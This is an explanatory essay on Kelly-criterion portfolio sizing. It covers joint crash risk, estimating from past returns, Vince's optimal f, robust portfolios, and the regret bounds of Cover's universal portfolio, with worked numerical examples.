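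Investors who rebalance ordinary shares frequently can often choose a Kelly portfolio using only means and covariances. Laureti and colleagues show that if returns and volatilities are small and there is no riskless asset, the Kelly portfolio lies on Markowitz's efficient frontier, the set of portfolios whose mean return can't be raised without adding variance and whose variance can't be reduced without lowering the mean. In 1971 Thorp likewise thought that the mean-variance approximation worked for portfolios of many "typical" securities, but he said it failed badly in some practical cases, including hedges.

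Thorp also gave an example in which mean and variance don't identify the better investment. One investment pays between 1 and 3, another pays between 10 and 100, and the two are perfectly correlated. Nobody would choose the first, because even its best payoff is lower than the second's worst. But mean-variance analysis counts both as efficient, because the second has a higher variance as well as a higher mean. A Kelly investor would never choose the first, since a larger payoff always has a larger logarithm.

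### When everything falls at once

Share prices sometimes crash together even if they are only loosely related at other times. Suppose each of two shares has a 2% chance of losing 80% in a year, and is otherwise equally likely to gain 30% or lose 10%. If the shares are independent, they almost never crash in the same year. Now suppose they always crash together, but in ordinary years they move in opposite directions about 70% of the time. The correlation is still zero, because the ordinary years cancel the effect of the crashes on it.

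With cash earning nothing and borrowing free, the investor's growth rates are as follows.

| Holding | Independent shares | Shares that crash together |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of wealth in each, no borrowing | 6.5% | 5.6% |
| 62% of wealth in each, borrowing 24% | 7.5% | 1.0% |

The best holding is 62% of wealth in each share if the shares are independent, and 50% in each if they crash together. An investor who mistakes the second case for the first loses most of the growth, because a joint crash wipes out over 99% of their wealth. Investors who don't borrow lose much less. The rule based only on means and pairwise products would put 120% of wealth in each share in both cases, and the investor would then lose nearly twice what they own in a joint crash.

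*Systemic Risk and International Portfolio Choice* (2004) reached a similar conclusion with a model of international shares that combined ordinary price movements with sudden jumps that hit every country at the same time. The jumps reduced the benefit of diversification, but the resulting loss was small except for investors with very high leverage, for whom it was large.

Tail dependence is the tendency of extreme losses to coincide. Its coefficient is the limit, as q approaches zero, of the chance that one asset has a return among its worst q% when the other does too. For two assets with jointly normal returns and a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 13% when q is 1 and 5% when q is 0.1, and it continues to fall towards zero. If the returns instead follow a joint Student's t distribution with the same correlation and four degrees of freedom, which has more extreme outcomes, the chance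 approaches about 25%.

*Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010) calls correlation a natural measure of dependence for normal returns and for the wider family of elliptical distributions. That family includes the t distribution, so even within it correlation does not determine how often extreme losses coincide. The paper emphasises copulas, which describe the dependence between assets separately from each asset's own distribution. An investor can change the copula in a model to alter the chance of a joint crash without changing those individual distributions.

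### Is the joint distribution too much to ask for?

In 1971 Thorp acknowledged that joint probabilities "would seem to be a much more severe requirement" than Markowitz's means, standard deviations and covariances, but he argued that in practice they were not. Markowitz had obtained his inputs from past returns, analysts' beliefs and statistical models, and Thorp thought each of these could supply enough extra information to estimate the expected logarithm. He also noted that Markowitz's method already required 4,950 covariances for 100 securities, and said that the Kelly rule needed "somewhat more information".

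An investor who had to specify every probability separately would need more numbers than the individual chances of heads and the correlations. Three coins require seven numbers, and the chances and correlations provide six. The missing one is the chance that all three land tails. With ten coins, the chances and correlations provide 55 of the 1,023 numbers needed, and with 100 coins, they provide 5,050 of about 10³⁰.

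Thorp's argument is stronger if the investor can model the joint distribution from a few assumptions, as was possible in Thorp's own trades. In late 1970, an institution that followed his methods bought Kaufman and Broad warrants and sold the company's shares short. Each warrant gave the right to buy one share from the company at $21.67, so the warrant's price depended closely on the share's. To illustrate the method, Thorp assumed that a warrant was worth half the share price when the share price was at most $44, and the share price minus $22 when it was higher. Any distribution for the share price then determines the joint distribution of the two prices.

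Thorp calculated a correlation of 0.99 between the two returns, but the price relationship is more informative. The institution bought four warrants for every three shares it sold short. At a share price of $40, that means $80 of warrants against $120 of shares. Under Thorp's assumption, the position loses money only if the share price ends between $40 and $48, and it loses at most $4. The correlation alone does not give this limit. The share price rose to almost $60, and in six months the institution made a profit of about 20% of the warrants' initial value.

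Of the institution's 200 completed hedges, 190 made money, six broke even and four lost. This is good evidence that an investor can apply the rule where contracts link the prices of two securities. It is weaker evidence for a portfolio of ordinary shares, since no contract determines how Apple's price moves with Caterpillar's. Thorp also credited the results to much better opportunities than usual.

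For ordinary shares, investors have to make assumptions to estimate joint probabilities. A regression might split each share's return into a part explained by the whole market's return and a part specific to the company. The investor still has to choose a distribution for the market return and decide whether the company-specific parts can all be bad at once. Similarly, an analyst who studies one company may have a good idea of its prospects but little idea of how likely it is to fail in the same year as fifty others.

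An investor can use past returns instead of listing probabilities. For each past period, the investor uses the assets' returns to calculate the factor by which a portfolio would have grown, then averages the logarithms of these factors. As Thorp said, the data needed for a covariance matrix are enough for this calculation. But the answer may depend on events too rare to appear in the data. An investor with 50 years of returns on the two shares that always crash together has a 36% chance of having seen no crash. Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki (2025), in *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options*, warn that the Kelly portfolio is highly sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities and payoffs, and can be far from optimal as a result.

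## Using past returns in place of the unknown distribution

To use past returns in place of listed probabilities, an investor treats the next period as a random draw from the record. Each of the n past periods supplies a row of numbers, the price relatives of all the assets in that period, and each row has probability 1/n. This is the empirical distribution. A portfolio with weights b then has the growth rate

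(1/n) [log(b·x_1) + log(b·x_2) + … + log(b·x_n)],

where x_t is the row for period t. The investor picks the weights that make this average largest, using the same conditions and algorithms as for any other joint distribution.

### The best portfolio in hindsight

A constant rebalanced portfolio is one that the investor trades back to the same weights at the start of every period. Over the record, a dollar in it would have grown to

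S_n(b) = (b·x_1)(b·x_2) … (b·x_n).

The logarithm of this product, divided by n, is the average above. So the weights that maximise the average log return are also those of the constant rebalanced portfolio that would have made the most money over the same period. *Universal Portfolios* (Cover, 1996) writes this as S*_n = exp(n W*(F_n)), where S*_n is the best final wealth, F_n is the empirical distribution and W* is the highest growth rate under it. The identity is arithmetic and holds for any record of returns. The investor makes an assumption only when expecting future returns to resemble that record.

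Cover's example uses two volatile New York shares over the 22 years to 1985. Iroquois Brands rose by a factor of 8.9 and Kin Ark by a factor of 4.1. An investor who rebalanced daily to 55% Iroquois and 45% Kin Ark would have multiplied wealth by 73.6, which is a growth rate of about 20% a year against 10% for Iroquois alone. Nobody in 1963 could have known those weights. An investor who adopted them in 1985 would have been betting that the next years would offer a similar mix of days. (Cover's own universal portfolio avoids that bet by spreading money over all possible weights.)

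The hindsight weights are easy to compute. For m assets, Chu and Li bound the shortfall of Cover's 1984 algorithm by log(m)/T after T steps. This bound is loose for daily data, since with ten assets it takes about 23,000 steps to ensure a shortfall of at most 0.01% a day.

### Keeping the dates aligned

Each row must contain returns from the same period, because the rows are the only evidence of how the assets move together. Suppose two assets each gain 20% in half of the periods and lose 10% in the other half, cash earns nothing, and the investor can borrow freely. Three records with these same individual returns, paired differently, give very different Kelly allocations.

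| What the record shows | Best holding, as a multiple of wealth | Growth rate per period |
|---|---|---|
| The assets always move together | 2.5 in total | 5.9% |
| All four combinations are equally common | 2.3 in each | 11.3% |
| The assets always move oppositely | No limit | No limit |

As with the two coins, assets that always move together act as one, and assets that always move oppositely form a perfect hedge.

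An investor who sorted or shuffled each column separately would lose the information about how the assets move together. If the assets actually move together and the investor uses the shuffled data to put 2.3 times their wealth in each, they hold 4.6 times their wealth in effectively one asset, and growth falls from 5.9% to 1.8%. A smaller mistake, such as pasting one column a row too low, can do more damage. If both assets rise one period and fall the next, the misaligned columns look like a perfect hedge, and the calculation puts no limit on borrowing. An investor who put ten times their wealth into the pair would lose everything in the next bad period.

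Correctly aligned data can also produce a false hedge. If an investor can borrow and sell short, and has at least as many assets as past periods, some combination of positions will usually have gained in every period. The empirical Kelly problem therefore tends to have no solution with, for example, 500 stocks and 250 trading days. Banning short sales and borrowing guarantees a solution, but it doesn't guarantee that past returns will forecast future returns well.

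### What the order of the rows could add

Reordering whole rows of the record doesn't change the weights, because a product doesn't depend on the order of its factors. A record with all its crashes in one month gives the same weights as one with the same crashes spread over decades. This is harmless if the periods are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, because the law of large numbers then brings the average log return of any fixed portfolio towards its true growth rate as the record lengthens. The weights that are best for the record also approach those that are best for the true distribution. *Sequential Portfolio Selection under Latent Side Information-Dependence Structure* (2025) gives the general reason by showing that if a sequence of distributions converges, any limit of their log-optimal portfolios is log-optimal for the limiting distribution.

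If returns depend on what came before, an investor who uses only the empirical distribution ignores useful information. In the alternating record, anyone who noticed the pattern would know the next return with certainty, but under the empirical distribution both returns are still equally likely and the optimal bet is 2.5 times wealth. *Sequential Portfolio Selection under Latent Side Information-Dependence Structure* instead uses conditional distributions, which give the probabilities of the next returns given everything observed so far. As information accumulates, these distributions converge, and so do the returns of the log-optimal portfolio.

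*Beating the Best Constant Rebalancing Portfolio in Long-Term Investment* (2025) instead replaces the single set of weights with k sets, chosen using the joint distribution of returns over k periods. If the periods are independent, the problem splits into k ordinary Kelly problems. Varying the weights could plausibly beat the best constant portfolio, which cannot exploit any pattern over time. But the investor now has to estimate a joint distribution across periods as well as assets from the same record of past returns.

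### Vince's optimal f

Ralph Vince, a programmer who writes for traders, popularised another way to size positions from past results. In *The Mathematics of Money Management* (Vince, 1992) he starts from a list of profits and losses on one unit, such as one share or one futures contract. Each result multiplies wealth by

1 + f × (result ÷ size of the worst loss).

The trader tries values of f between 0 and 1 and keeps the one that gives the highest product, which Vince calls the optimal f. It is the share of wealth that the trader will lose if the worst loss happens again. Dividing the worst loss by f gives the amount of wealth needed for each unit of the position.

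For a $100 share that is equally likely to gain $20 or lose $10, the optimal f is 0.25, so the trader holds one share for every $10/0.25 = $40 of wealth. The shares are then worth 100/40 = 2.5 times the trader's wealth, which is the Kelly fraction. *Optimal f and the Kelly Criterion* (Vince, 2009) gives the general conversion, in which optimal f equals the Kelly fraction times the worst loss as a share of the price, here 2.5 × 0.10 = 0.25.

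Vince devised the method partly because traders were forcing their results into the Kelly formula for bets with only two outcomes. His example is a run of nine trades: +9, +18, +7, +1, +10, −5, −3, −17 and −7. The optimal f is 0.24, or one unit for every $71. A trader who puts the average win and average loss into the two-outcome formula gets 0.16. Vince applies this figure to the worst loss of 17, which makes the position too small, and calculates that after 900 such trades the trader would have 3,491 times the original stake instead of 9,313 times. In the formula, the figure actually applies to the average loss of 8, so the trader would hold one unit for every $50, which is too much because averaging discards information about the individual trades.

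### Is optimal f different from Kelly?

Vince insists that traders should distinguish the Kelly fraction from the optimal f. He had met funds that treated the Kelly fraction as the share of wealth to put at risk, when it is a multiple of wealth to hold. Suppose a $1 share gains $2 or loses 50 cents with equal chance. The Kelly fraction is 0.75 and the optimal f is 0.375. A trader who risks losing 75% of wealth has to hold 1.5 times wealth in the share, twice the right amount. A win then multiplies wealth by 4 and a loss divides it by 4, so the growth rate is exactly zero. Datye (2012) proves in *Money Management Principles for Mechanical Traders* that wealth then swings between arbitrarily large and arbitrarily small values, contrary to Vince's claim that such a trader will certainly go broke.

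Vince also finds the scale from 0 to 1 more convenient. It lets a trader compare systems, and it suits short positions and futures contracts, where the trader pays no purchase price on which to base a return. The optimal f also gives the minimum fall in wealth that the trader should be ready for.

In an exchange that followed Vince's *The Kelly Criterion* (2010), the blogger Max Dama objected that putting f on this scale "is simply a change of units". Vince's own figures support Dama. For a coin that pays $2 or loses $1, the optimal f is 0.25. If the trader divides by a worst loss of $2 instead, f becomes 0.5 for the same coin, but the position is still one bet for every $4. Vince was right to warn that traders can misread f, but he accepted that the two methods are interchangeable after conversion.

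### The worst loss so far

Dama also complained that the worst loss is hard to specify. A week after Google's shares began trading, their price history was useless for estimating it, and the true worst case was losing everything. Vince had already written in 1992 that traders should expect losses larger than any in their records, and advised against shrinking the historical worst loss when markets were calm.

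Datye defines the scale by the largest possible loss instead of the largest observed one. For a share, this is 100% of the price, or less if the trader uses a stop-loss order, which triggers a sale once the price falls to a set level. Short positions have no largest possible loss, so he suggests 200% as a practical compromise.

Changing the scale does not protect the investor, however. For the asset that gains 20% or loses 10%, dividing by a worst loss of 50% raises f from 0.25 to 1.25 and leaves the holding at 2.5 times wealth. The holding changes only if the investor adds the larger loss to the list of outcomes and gives it a probability. With a 1% chance of losing 50%, and the other two outcomes still equally likely, the best holding drops to about 1.5 times wealth. Steve Ellison, a trader who took part in the 2010 exchange, added the 22% fall of 19 October 1987 to his results when he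 sized one-day trades. Sometimes this made the expected profit negative, which under the formula meant not trading. One more loss of 17 would likewise make the total of Vince's nine trades negative.

Vince replied that the worst loss matters less than the probability of a winning period, and he took that probability to be the upper limit of the optimal f. He proposed setting f to half that probability when the future is uncertain. His limit is correct if all losses are the same size, but it fails in the crash example, where the chance of a gain is 49.5% and the optimal f, measured against the 50% loss, is 0.73. The correct limit is one minus the probability of the worst loss.

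### Tables of joint scenarios

In *The Handbook of Portfolio Mathematics* (2007), Vince combines several trading systems by listing scenarios for each and their joint probabilities. He calls it a bad idea to rely on correlations between pairs. Each row of the resulting table holds one outcome per system, so the table is an empirical distribution whose rows can have different weights. For two coins that each pay $2 or lose $1, his post *Approximating opf with p/2 or something* (2011) gives an optimal f of 0.23 for each if they are uncorrelated and 0.125 for each if they always match. These are the answers for the two assets above in different units, since 0.23 corresponds to 2.3 times wealth and 0.125 to 1.25 times.

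*Leverage Space Portfolio Modeler*, an R-Forge package for Vince's method, includes a twelve-row table of three systems from his 2009 book. Four of the rows contain each system's worst loss.

| Probability | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/13 | −$150 | $253 | $533 |
| 1/13 | −$45 | −$1,000 | $220 |
| 2/13 | −$45 | −$64 | $220 |
| 1/13 | $13 | −$64 | −$500 |

Each row multiplies wealth by 1 + f_A(A/150) + f_B(B/1,000) + f_C(C/500). If no f can be negative, the average logarithm of this multiplier over the twelve rows is highest when f_A is about 1.05, f_B is zero and f_C is about 0.86. System B makes only 69 cents per unit on average, too little to justify its risk alongside A and C. The value for A is above 1, outside Vince's scale, because C made $533 in the scenario where A had its worst loss. If A and C ever had their worst losses together, the investor would lose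 almost twice their wealth, and twelve rows are weak evidence that this can't happen.

Even without such a coincidence, a repeat of C's worst loss would leave the investor with 23% of their wealth. Vince wrote in 2007 that he knew of no professional fund that had traded at the optimal f. His later model therefore maximizes growth subject to a limit on drawdown, a fall in wealth from an earlier level. A user of the R-Forge package can require, for example, at most a 10% chance of a 20% drawdown within 12 periods. *A General Framework for Portfolio Theory. Part I* (2017) proves for a broad class of risk measures that the best growth rate is a concave function of the risk allowed. The first units of risk bring the most growth, so an investor who takes slightly less risk than the Kelly portfolio gives up little growth.

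### How far back to look

An investor who uses a short window of recent periods assumes that the near future will resemble the recent past and that the window is long enough to show what can happen. For the earlier asset that gains 20% or loses 10% with equal chance, a ten-period window has a 17% chance of containing seven or more gains. The investor would then hold at least 5.5 times wealth in the asset, although long-run growth falls to zero at 5 times. With 100 periods, the chance of going past that point is below 0.1%, but if each period is a year, the window is useful only if the asset has stayed the same for a century. Giving recent periods more weight is a compromise between short and long windows, but the investor must still decide how quickly the past stops being relevant.

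The investor also has to decide whether to carry over dollar or percentage changes from older periods. Vince's 1992 book gives an example of four trades in one share. The first two made $2 and lost $3 when the price was $20, and the other two made $10 and lost $5 when it was $50. The price is now $100. Using the dollar amounts, the trader would hold one share for every $29 of wealth, a position worth 3.4 times wealth. Using percentages of the price at the time of each trade, the trader would hold one share for every $167, or 0.6 times wealth. Holding 3.4 times wealth through the same four percentage changes would lose 27%. Vince prefers percentages, but he adds that if the choice makes much difference, the trader is probably using data that are too old.

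### Resampling, fitted models and robust portfolios

Resampling means repeatedly drawing n whole rows at random from the record, with replacement, and recalculating the portfolio from each sample. Drawing whole rows keeps the assets' returns aligned by date. If the weights vary a lot between samples, the record is too short to determine them. A crash confined to one row will be missing from about 37% of the samples, so the investor can see how much the weights depend on it. Resampling cannot produce a crash that never happened, and drawing rows one at a time assumes that periods are independent. Drawing blocks of consecutive rows preserves some of the dependence between periods.

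Resampling is more useful for judging drawdowns because they depend on the order of the returns, while final wealth under fixed weights does not. Vince points out in the *Handbook* that the drawdown in a trader's history comes from only one of the many orders the same trades could have come in.

A fitted model can include losses larger than any in the record, which is why Vince recommends using one. The investor chooses a type of distribution, such as the normal or Student's t, and uses the data to set its parameters. The fit depends mostly on ordinary periods, so the investor has to assume that the chosen shape also holds in the extremes, where there are few data to check it. In *Wasserstein-Kelly Portfolios*, Li (2023) describes a choice between the risk that a model has the wrong shape and the risk of fitting accidents of the sample when using the raw record.

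Li instead chooses the portfolio with the best growth rate under the worst distribution within a given distance of the empirical one. The distance measures roughly how far the past returns would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Li's set of distributions includes losses that have never occurred, which earlier work by Sun and Boyd could not allow for because it changed only the probabilities of past returns. Li uses the logarithms of price relatives because moving ordinary returns could push a loss past 100%, where the logarithm of wealth is undefined. This method assumes less about the future than using the raw record does, but the investor has to choose the distance. A distance of zero gives the empirical Kelly portfolio, and the weights become equal as the distance grows.

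To test the method, Li picked ten S&P 500 shares at random, chose the weights from daily returns in 2019, and followed the portfolios from January 2020 to February 2023. Over 1,000 repetitions, the robust portfolios had higher returns, lower volatility and smaller drawdowns than the empirical Kelly portfolio. The repetitions are good evidence that the result doesn't depend on which shares an investor picks, but they all used the same training year and the same test period, which began just before the pandemic crash.

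## How Cover's universal portfolio works

Cover's universal portfolio, which he first published in 1991, is designed to grow at nearly the same rate as the best constant rebalanced portfolio in hindsight. It doesn't require future returns to resemble past ones, or even to follow a probability distribution.

Regret is the logarithm of the best constant rebalanced portfolio's final wealth minus the logarithm of the investor's own, so a regret of 0.69 means the investor finishes with half as much as that portfolio. Cover proved that the universal portfolio's regret per period tends to zero for every sequence of price relatives within fixed limits, and later proofs removed the limits.

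The best constant rebalanced portfolio is a demanding target. It does at least as well as the best single asset, because putting everything into one asset counts as a constant rebalanced portfolio. If returns are independent draws from one distribution, the Kelly portfolio without borrowing or short sales is also a constant rebalanced portfolio. The universal portfolio then reaches the Kelly growth rate in the long run, even though the investor doesn't know the distribution.

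### Averaging over all possible weights

Simpler rules fail in some markets. Suppose a stock doubles and then halves while cash keeps its value. An investor who starts with half in each, then switches to whichever weights have done best so far, will put everything into the stock just before it halves. A dollar becomes $1.50 and then $0.75. *The Cost of Achieving the Best Portfolio in Hindsight* (Ordentlich and Cover, 1997) shows that the same rule can bankrupt an investor in two periods. Rebalancing to half in each asset every period is safer, but if one asset always doubles and the other always loses everything invested in it, the investor's wealth never grows, while the best portfolio doubles every period.

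Cover's method works as if the investor divided the starting money evenly among a very large number of managers, one for every possible set of weights. Each manager rebalances to their own weights every period, and no money moves between managers. Those who have done well control more of the money, so their weights count for more in the total. After k periods, the investor's weights are

b̂_{k+1} = ∫ b S_k(b) db / ∫ S_k(b) db,

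where S_k(b) is what a dollar would have grown to with weights b. The integrals run over all non-negative weights that sum to 1. Before any returns arrive, the formula gives every asset the same weight.

In the example, let b be the weight of the stock. The investor starts at b̂_1 = 0.5 and has $1.50 after the stock doubles. A manager with weight b now has 1 + b, so the next weight is

b̂_2 = ∫ b(1 + b) db / ∫ (1 + b) db = (5/6)/(3/2) = 0.556,

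with both integrals from 0 to 1. If the investor had not traded, the stock would make up two-thirds of the portfolio. So the investor sells some stock after it rises, but not enough to return to 50%. When the stock halves, wealth falls by a factor of 1 − 0.556/2 = 0.722, to $1.083. The best constant rebalanced portfolio holds 50% in the stock and ends with $1.125, so the regret is 0.04.

The final wealth is easier to find by averaging what all the managers end up with. In period k, the investor's wealth changes by the factor

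b̂_k·x_k = ∫ (b·x_k) S_{k−1}(b) db / ∫ S_{k−1}(b) db = ∫ S_k(b) db / ∫ S_{k−1}(b) db.

The numerator for each period is the denominator for the next. When we multiply the factors together, everything cancels except the last numerator and the first denominator:

Ŝ_n = ∫ S_n(b) db / ∫ db.

So the universal portfolio's final wealth Ŝ_n is the plain average of the wealth of all constant rebalanced portfolios. In the example, a manager with weight b ends with (1 + b)(1 − b/2), and the average of this over b from 0 to 1 is 1.083, as before.

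Like the best weights in hindsight, that average doesn't depend on the order of the returns. If the stock halves first and then doubles, the second weight is 0.444 instead of 0.556, but the investor still ends with $1.083. Cover also proves that the universal portfolio never ends below the geometric mean of what the individual assets would have earned.

### Why regret grows slowly

An average can keep up with the best because portfolios with similar weights earn similar amounts. Blum and Kalai (1999), in *Universal Portfolios With and Without Transaction Costs*, turned this idea into a short proof. Let b* be the best weights in hindsight for m assets over n periods, and let S*_n be the wealth they produce. Consider any weights of the form

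b = (1 − α) b* + α z,

where α is between 0 and 1 and z is any other set of weights. Out of each dollar, a share 1 − α is invested exactly as in b*, so b earns at least 1 − α times as much as b* in every period. After n periods, its wealth is at least (1 − α)^n S*_n.

For a given α, the portfolios of this form are a copy of the whole set of portfolios, scaled by α in each of its m − 1 dimensions, so they start with a share α^(m−1) of the money. With α = 1/(n + 1), that share is 1/(n + 1)^(m−1), and each of these portfolios ends with more than 1/e of the best wealth. The regret is therefore at most (m − 1) log(n + 1) + 1.

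Blum and Kalai remove the extra 1 by counting the portfolios at every distance from b*. If we pick b at random and take the smallest α that works, the chance that it is at most a is a^(m−1). The average of (1 − α)^n is then exactly

(m − 1)! n! / (n + m − 1)!,

which is at least 1/(n + 1)^(m−1). So

regret ≤ (m − 1) log(n + 1).

Each extra asset adds log(n + 1) to the bound, where n is the number of periods, so doubling n adds only about 0.7 per extra asset. The regret per period therefore tends to zero as n grows. The proof requires no assumptions about the returns and holds even if an asset loses all its value.

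### Starting with more money near the edges

The bound is exact in a market that resembles Kelly's racetrack. Suppose an investor can buy two kinds of ticket each period, and one kind returns its price while the other returns nothing. If the first kind pays every time, a portfolio with weight b on it turns $1 into b^n dollars after n periods. The best weight is 1, which keeps the whole dollar. The universal portfolio ends with the average of b^n over all weights from 0 to 1, which is 1/(n + 1) dollars. It ends with less because only a small share of its money started in portfolios with b close to 1.

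Cover and Ordentlich (1996), in *Universal Portfolios with Side Information*, therefore divide the starting money unevenly. They use the Dirichlet(1/2) distribution, which has a density proportional to 1/√(b_1 b_2 … b_m) and puts more money on portfolios that hold little of some assets. With two assets, 41% of the money starts in portfolios with over 90% in one asset, compared with 20% under the uniform distribution. The investor then averages over portfolios as before. The result is

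regret ≤ ((m − 1)/2) log(n + 1) + log 2,

which is about half the uniform bound.

Their proof breaks each portfolio into simpler strategies. A "plunger" is an imaginary investor who puts all their money into one asset each period, following a fixed schedule regardless of returns. A constant rebalanced portfolio earns the same as a group of plungers, one for every possible schedule, where the plunger with schedule j_1, …, j_n starts with a share b_{j_1} × … × b_{j_n} of the money. The universal portfolio is equivalent to the same group, except that each plunger starts with the average of these shares over all constant rebalanced portfolios. Each plunger earns the same return in either group, so the ratio of the groups' final wealth can't exceed the largest ratio of any plunger's two starting shares, which doesn't depend on the returns. The ticket market is the worst case because all but one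 of the plungers lose everything.

The starting shares add up to 1, so they can also serve as probabilities for sequences of symbols. Cover and Ordentlich could then take their bound from data compression, where the same ratio determines how much longer a message becomes if the coder doesn't know how common each symbol is. *On Universal Portfolios with Continuous Side Information* (Bhatt, Ryu and Kim, 2022) states the general rule that any method of assigning probabilities to sequences yields a portfolio with no more worst-case regret than the method itself.

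### Why no strategy can do much better

Ordentlich and Cover found the largest fraction of the best constant rebalanced portfolio's wealth that a strategy can guarantee. With two kinds of ticket and two periods, there are four possible markets, depending on which ticket pays each time. Any strategy's final wealth, added up over the four markets, is exactly $1, because the strategy must divide its money between the two tickets each period. The best constant rebalanced portfolio for each market ends with $1 in the two markets where the same ticket pays twice and $0.25 in the other two, for a total of $2.50. No strategy can therefore guarantee more than 1/2.5, or 40%, of the best portfolio's wealth in all four markets.

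For n periods, the same argument limits the guaranteed share to V_n, where

1/V_n = Σ C(n, k) (k/n)^k ((n − k)/n)^(n−k),

with k running from 0 to n. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways the first ticket can pay k times, and the other two factors give the best wealth in each of those markets. Ordentlich and Cover also construct a strategy that achieves V_n in every market, not only with tickets. For two assets, the guarantees compare as follows.

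| Periods | Uniform | Dirichlet(1/2) | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 37.5% | 40% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| 2,520 | 0.04% | 1.1% | 1.6% |

With m assets, V_n shrinks in proportion to n^(−(m−1)/2), so a worst-case regret of about ((m − 1)/2) log n is unavoidable. To achieve V_n exactly, an investor must know the number of periods in advance. The Dirichlet(1/2) portfolio doesn't require this, and its guarantee stays within a constant factor of V_n.

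### What the guarantee is worth over ten years

Ten years of daily trading is about 2,520 periods. With ten stocks, the uniform bound on regret is 9 log 2,521, or about 70, and the Dirichlet bound is about 36. Even the best strategy has a worst-case regret of about 30. By comparison, a portfolio that grows at 20% a year has a total log growth of 2 in ten years, and one that multiplies wealth a hundredfold has 4.6. An investor with a regret of 36 would have about one four-quadrillionth of the best portfolio's wealth, so the guarantee does not rule out losing practically everything.

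The Dirichlet bound on regret for ten stocks takes about 6,500 years to fall to 1% a year. Trading monthly lowers the bound a little, because it depends on the number of periods, not their length, but the bound is still 22 after ten years.

Aiming only to match the best single stock is less ambitious but gives a more useful guarantee. Blum and Kalai note that an investor who splits their money equally among m stocks and never trades always has at least 1/m of what they would have had by investing everything in the best one. With ten stocks, the regret is at most log 10 = 2.3, however long the investor waits. *Super-Replication of the Best Pairs Trade in Hindsight* (2018) proposes the best rebalanced pair of stocks as an intermediate target, because with many assets an investor has to wait "a tremendously long time" to pull away from market averages.

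Actual regret can be far below these bounds because shares don't behave like tickets that become worthless. For Iroquois Brands and Kin Ark, the two volatile shares in Cover's 22-year example, regret was 0.64, compared with a uniform bound of about 8.6.

### Markets with a clear best mix

Cover's original theorems give a sharper estimate when the best portfolio holds some of every asset. For two assets, let J be the average over all periods of

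((x_1 − x_2)/(b*·x))²,

which measures how much it matters that an investor holds the wrong weights. Near the best weight b*, wealth has the shape of a bell curve:

S_n(b) ≈ S*_n exp(−nJ (b − b*)²/2).

The universal portfolio's wealth is the area under this curve, so

Ŝ_n/S*_n ≈ √(2π/(nJ)).

In the market where a stock doubles or halves, J is 4/9. After 50 doublings and 50 halvings, the best portfolio turns $1 into $361, and the formula gives $136 for the universal portfolio. The exact figure is $135, a regret of about 1, compared with the uniform bound of 4.6.

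For m assets, the ratio becomes

(m − 1)! (2π/n)^((m−1)/2) / √|J|,

where |J| is the determinant of a matrix that measures the same sensitivity for all the weights together. Regret then grows like ((m − 1)/2) log n even with uniform starting money, because the uniform distribution does badly only when the best weights are near an edge. But this result needs more than the worst-case bounds do. Price relatives must stay within fixed limits, and the curve of growth rate against weights must settle into a fixed shape with a single peak at which every asset has a positive weight.

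As the double-or-halve market with a second stock showed, the best portfolio may leave some assets out. Cover's remedy is to split the starting money equally among all nonempty subsets of the assets and run a universal portfolio within each. With ten stocks there are 1,023 subsets, so the split adds at most log 1,023 = 6.9 to the regret of running a universal portfolio on the best subset alone. If the best portfolio holds only three stocks, the worst-case regret is then 6.9 + 2 log 2,521, or about 23 instead of 70.

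Cover's estimate also requires enough time for the peak to become narrow, and ten years of ordinary share prices is too short. Suppose two shares' daily returns typically differ by 2 percentage points, so J is about 0.0004. Over 2,520 days, nJ is only about 1, and the bell curve is wider than the whole range of weights from 0 to 1. If the best weight in hindsight is 80%, the universal portfolio will have moved only from 50% to about 52% after ten years. Its regret is only 0.08 because all the weights earned similar amounts. An investor who kept rebalancing to half in each share would have had a lower regret of 0.045. Cover warned that n "may need to be quite large" before the universal portfolio clearly outperforms the individual stocks.

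Ordentlich and Cover reach a similarly favourable figure from a standard model of share prices. They consider a stock and a bond, with a stock price that moves continuously and has a constant volatility σ (the standard deviation of its yearly return). An investor who knows σ and can trade continuously needs

1 + √(σ²T/(2π))

dollars to be sure of matching what $1 in the best mix would have earned after T years. With a volatility of 20%, that is $1.25 for ten years, so the investor can guarantee 80% of the best wealth. The number of trades no longer matters. But the strategy depends on the model, and a sudden crash would break the guarantee.

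### Leverage, short sales and changing weights

Even with no regret, an investor's wealth can grow much more slowly than an unrestricted Kelly investor's, because the benchmark excludes borrowing and short sales. With the earlier asset that gains 20% or loses 10%, the Kelly investor borrows, and their wealth grows at 5.9% a period. The best portfolio without borrowing grows at 3.8%, and the universal portfolio's growth rate approaches that figure.

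Cover suggests treating a leveraged holding as another asset. If an investor borrows $1 at interest rate r to hold $2 of a stock, each dollar of the investor's own money becomes 2x − 1 − r, where x is the stock's price relative. The investor could add a short position the same way, and it would turn a dollar into 2 − x if cash earns nothing. The method works only if these amounts can't become negative, so in any one period the stock must not fall by more than about half if the investor is leveraged, or more than double if the investor is short. Each new asset adds about 3.9 to the Dirichlet bound over 2,520 days.

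*Cover's Rebalancing Option With Discrete Hindsight Optimization* (2019) instead restricts the target to the best of a short list of rebalancing rules, which may include leveraged ones, in a market with continuous trading. With no time limit, matching the best of n rules costs n dollars for each dollar in the target, the same as putting a dollar into every rule. With a fixed time limit, it costs less if the rules are close together.

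The benchmark also keeps the same weights whatever the state of the market. Cover and Ordentlich relax this restriction with side information, a signal that identifies which of k states the market is in. The benchmark may use different weights in each state, and the investor runs a separate universal portfolio for each. Suppose the stock strictly alternates between doubling and halving, and the signal shows whether its price is currently above its starting level. An investor who understood the signal would hold the stock only before it doubles and would turn $1 into 2^50, about a quadrillion dollars, in 100 periods. An investor using the universal portfolios doesn't know in advance what the signal means, but ends with at least 1/204 of that amount. The best constant weights would turn $1 into only $361.

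However, the regret bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, so adding a useless signal weakens the investor's guarantee without any benefit. The investor must also decide in advance how to sort market conditions into states. Bhatt and colleagues remove this requirement for signals that can take any value, such as yesterday's return. Their portfolio competes with the best sorting rule from a limited class, such as all rules that split days by whether yesterday's return was above some threshold. Their guarantee requires some statistical regularity in the signal, though.

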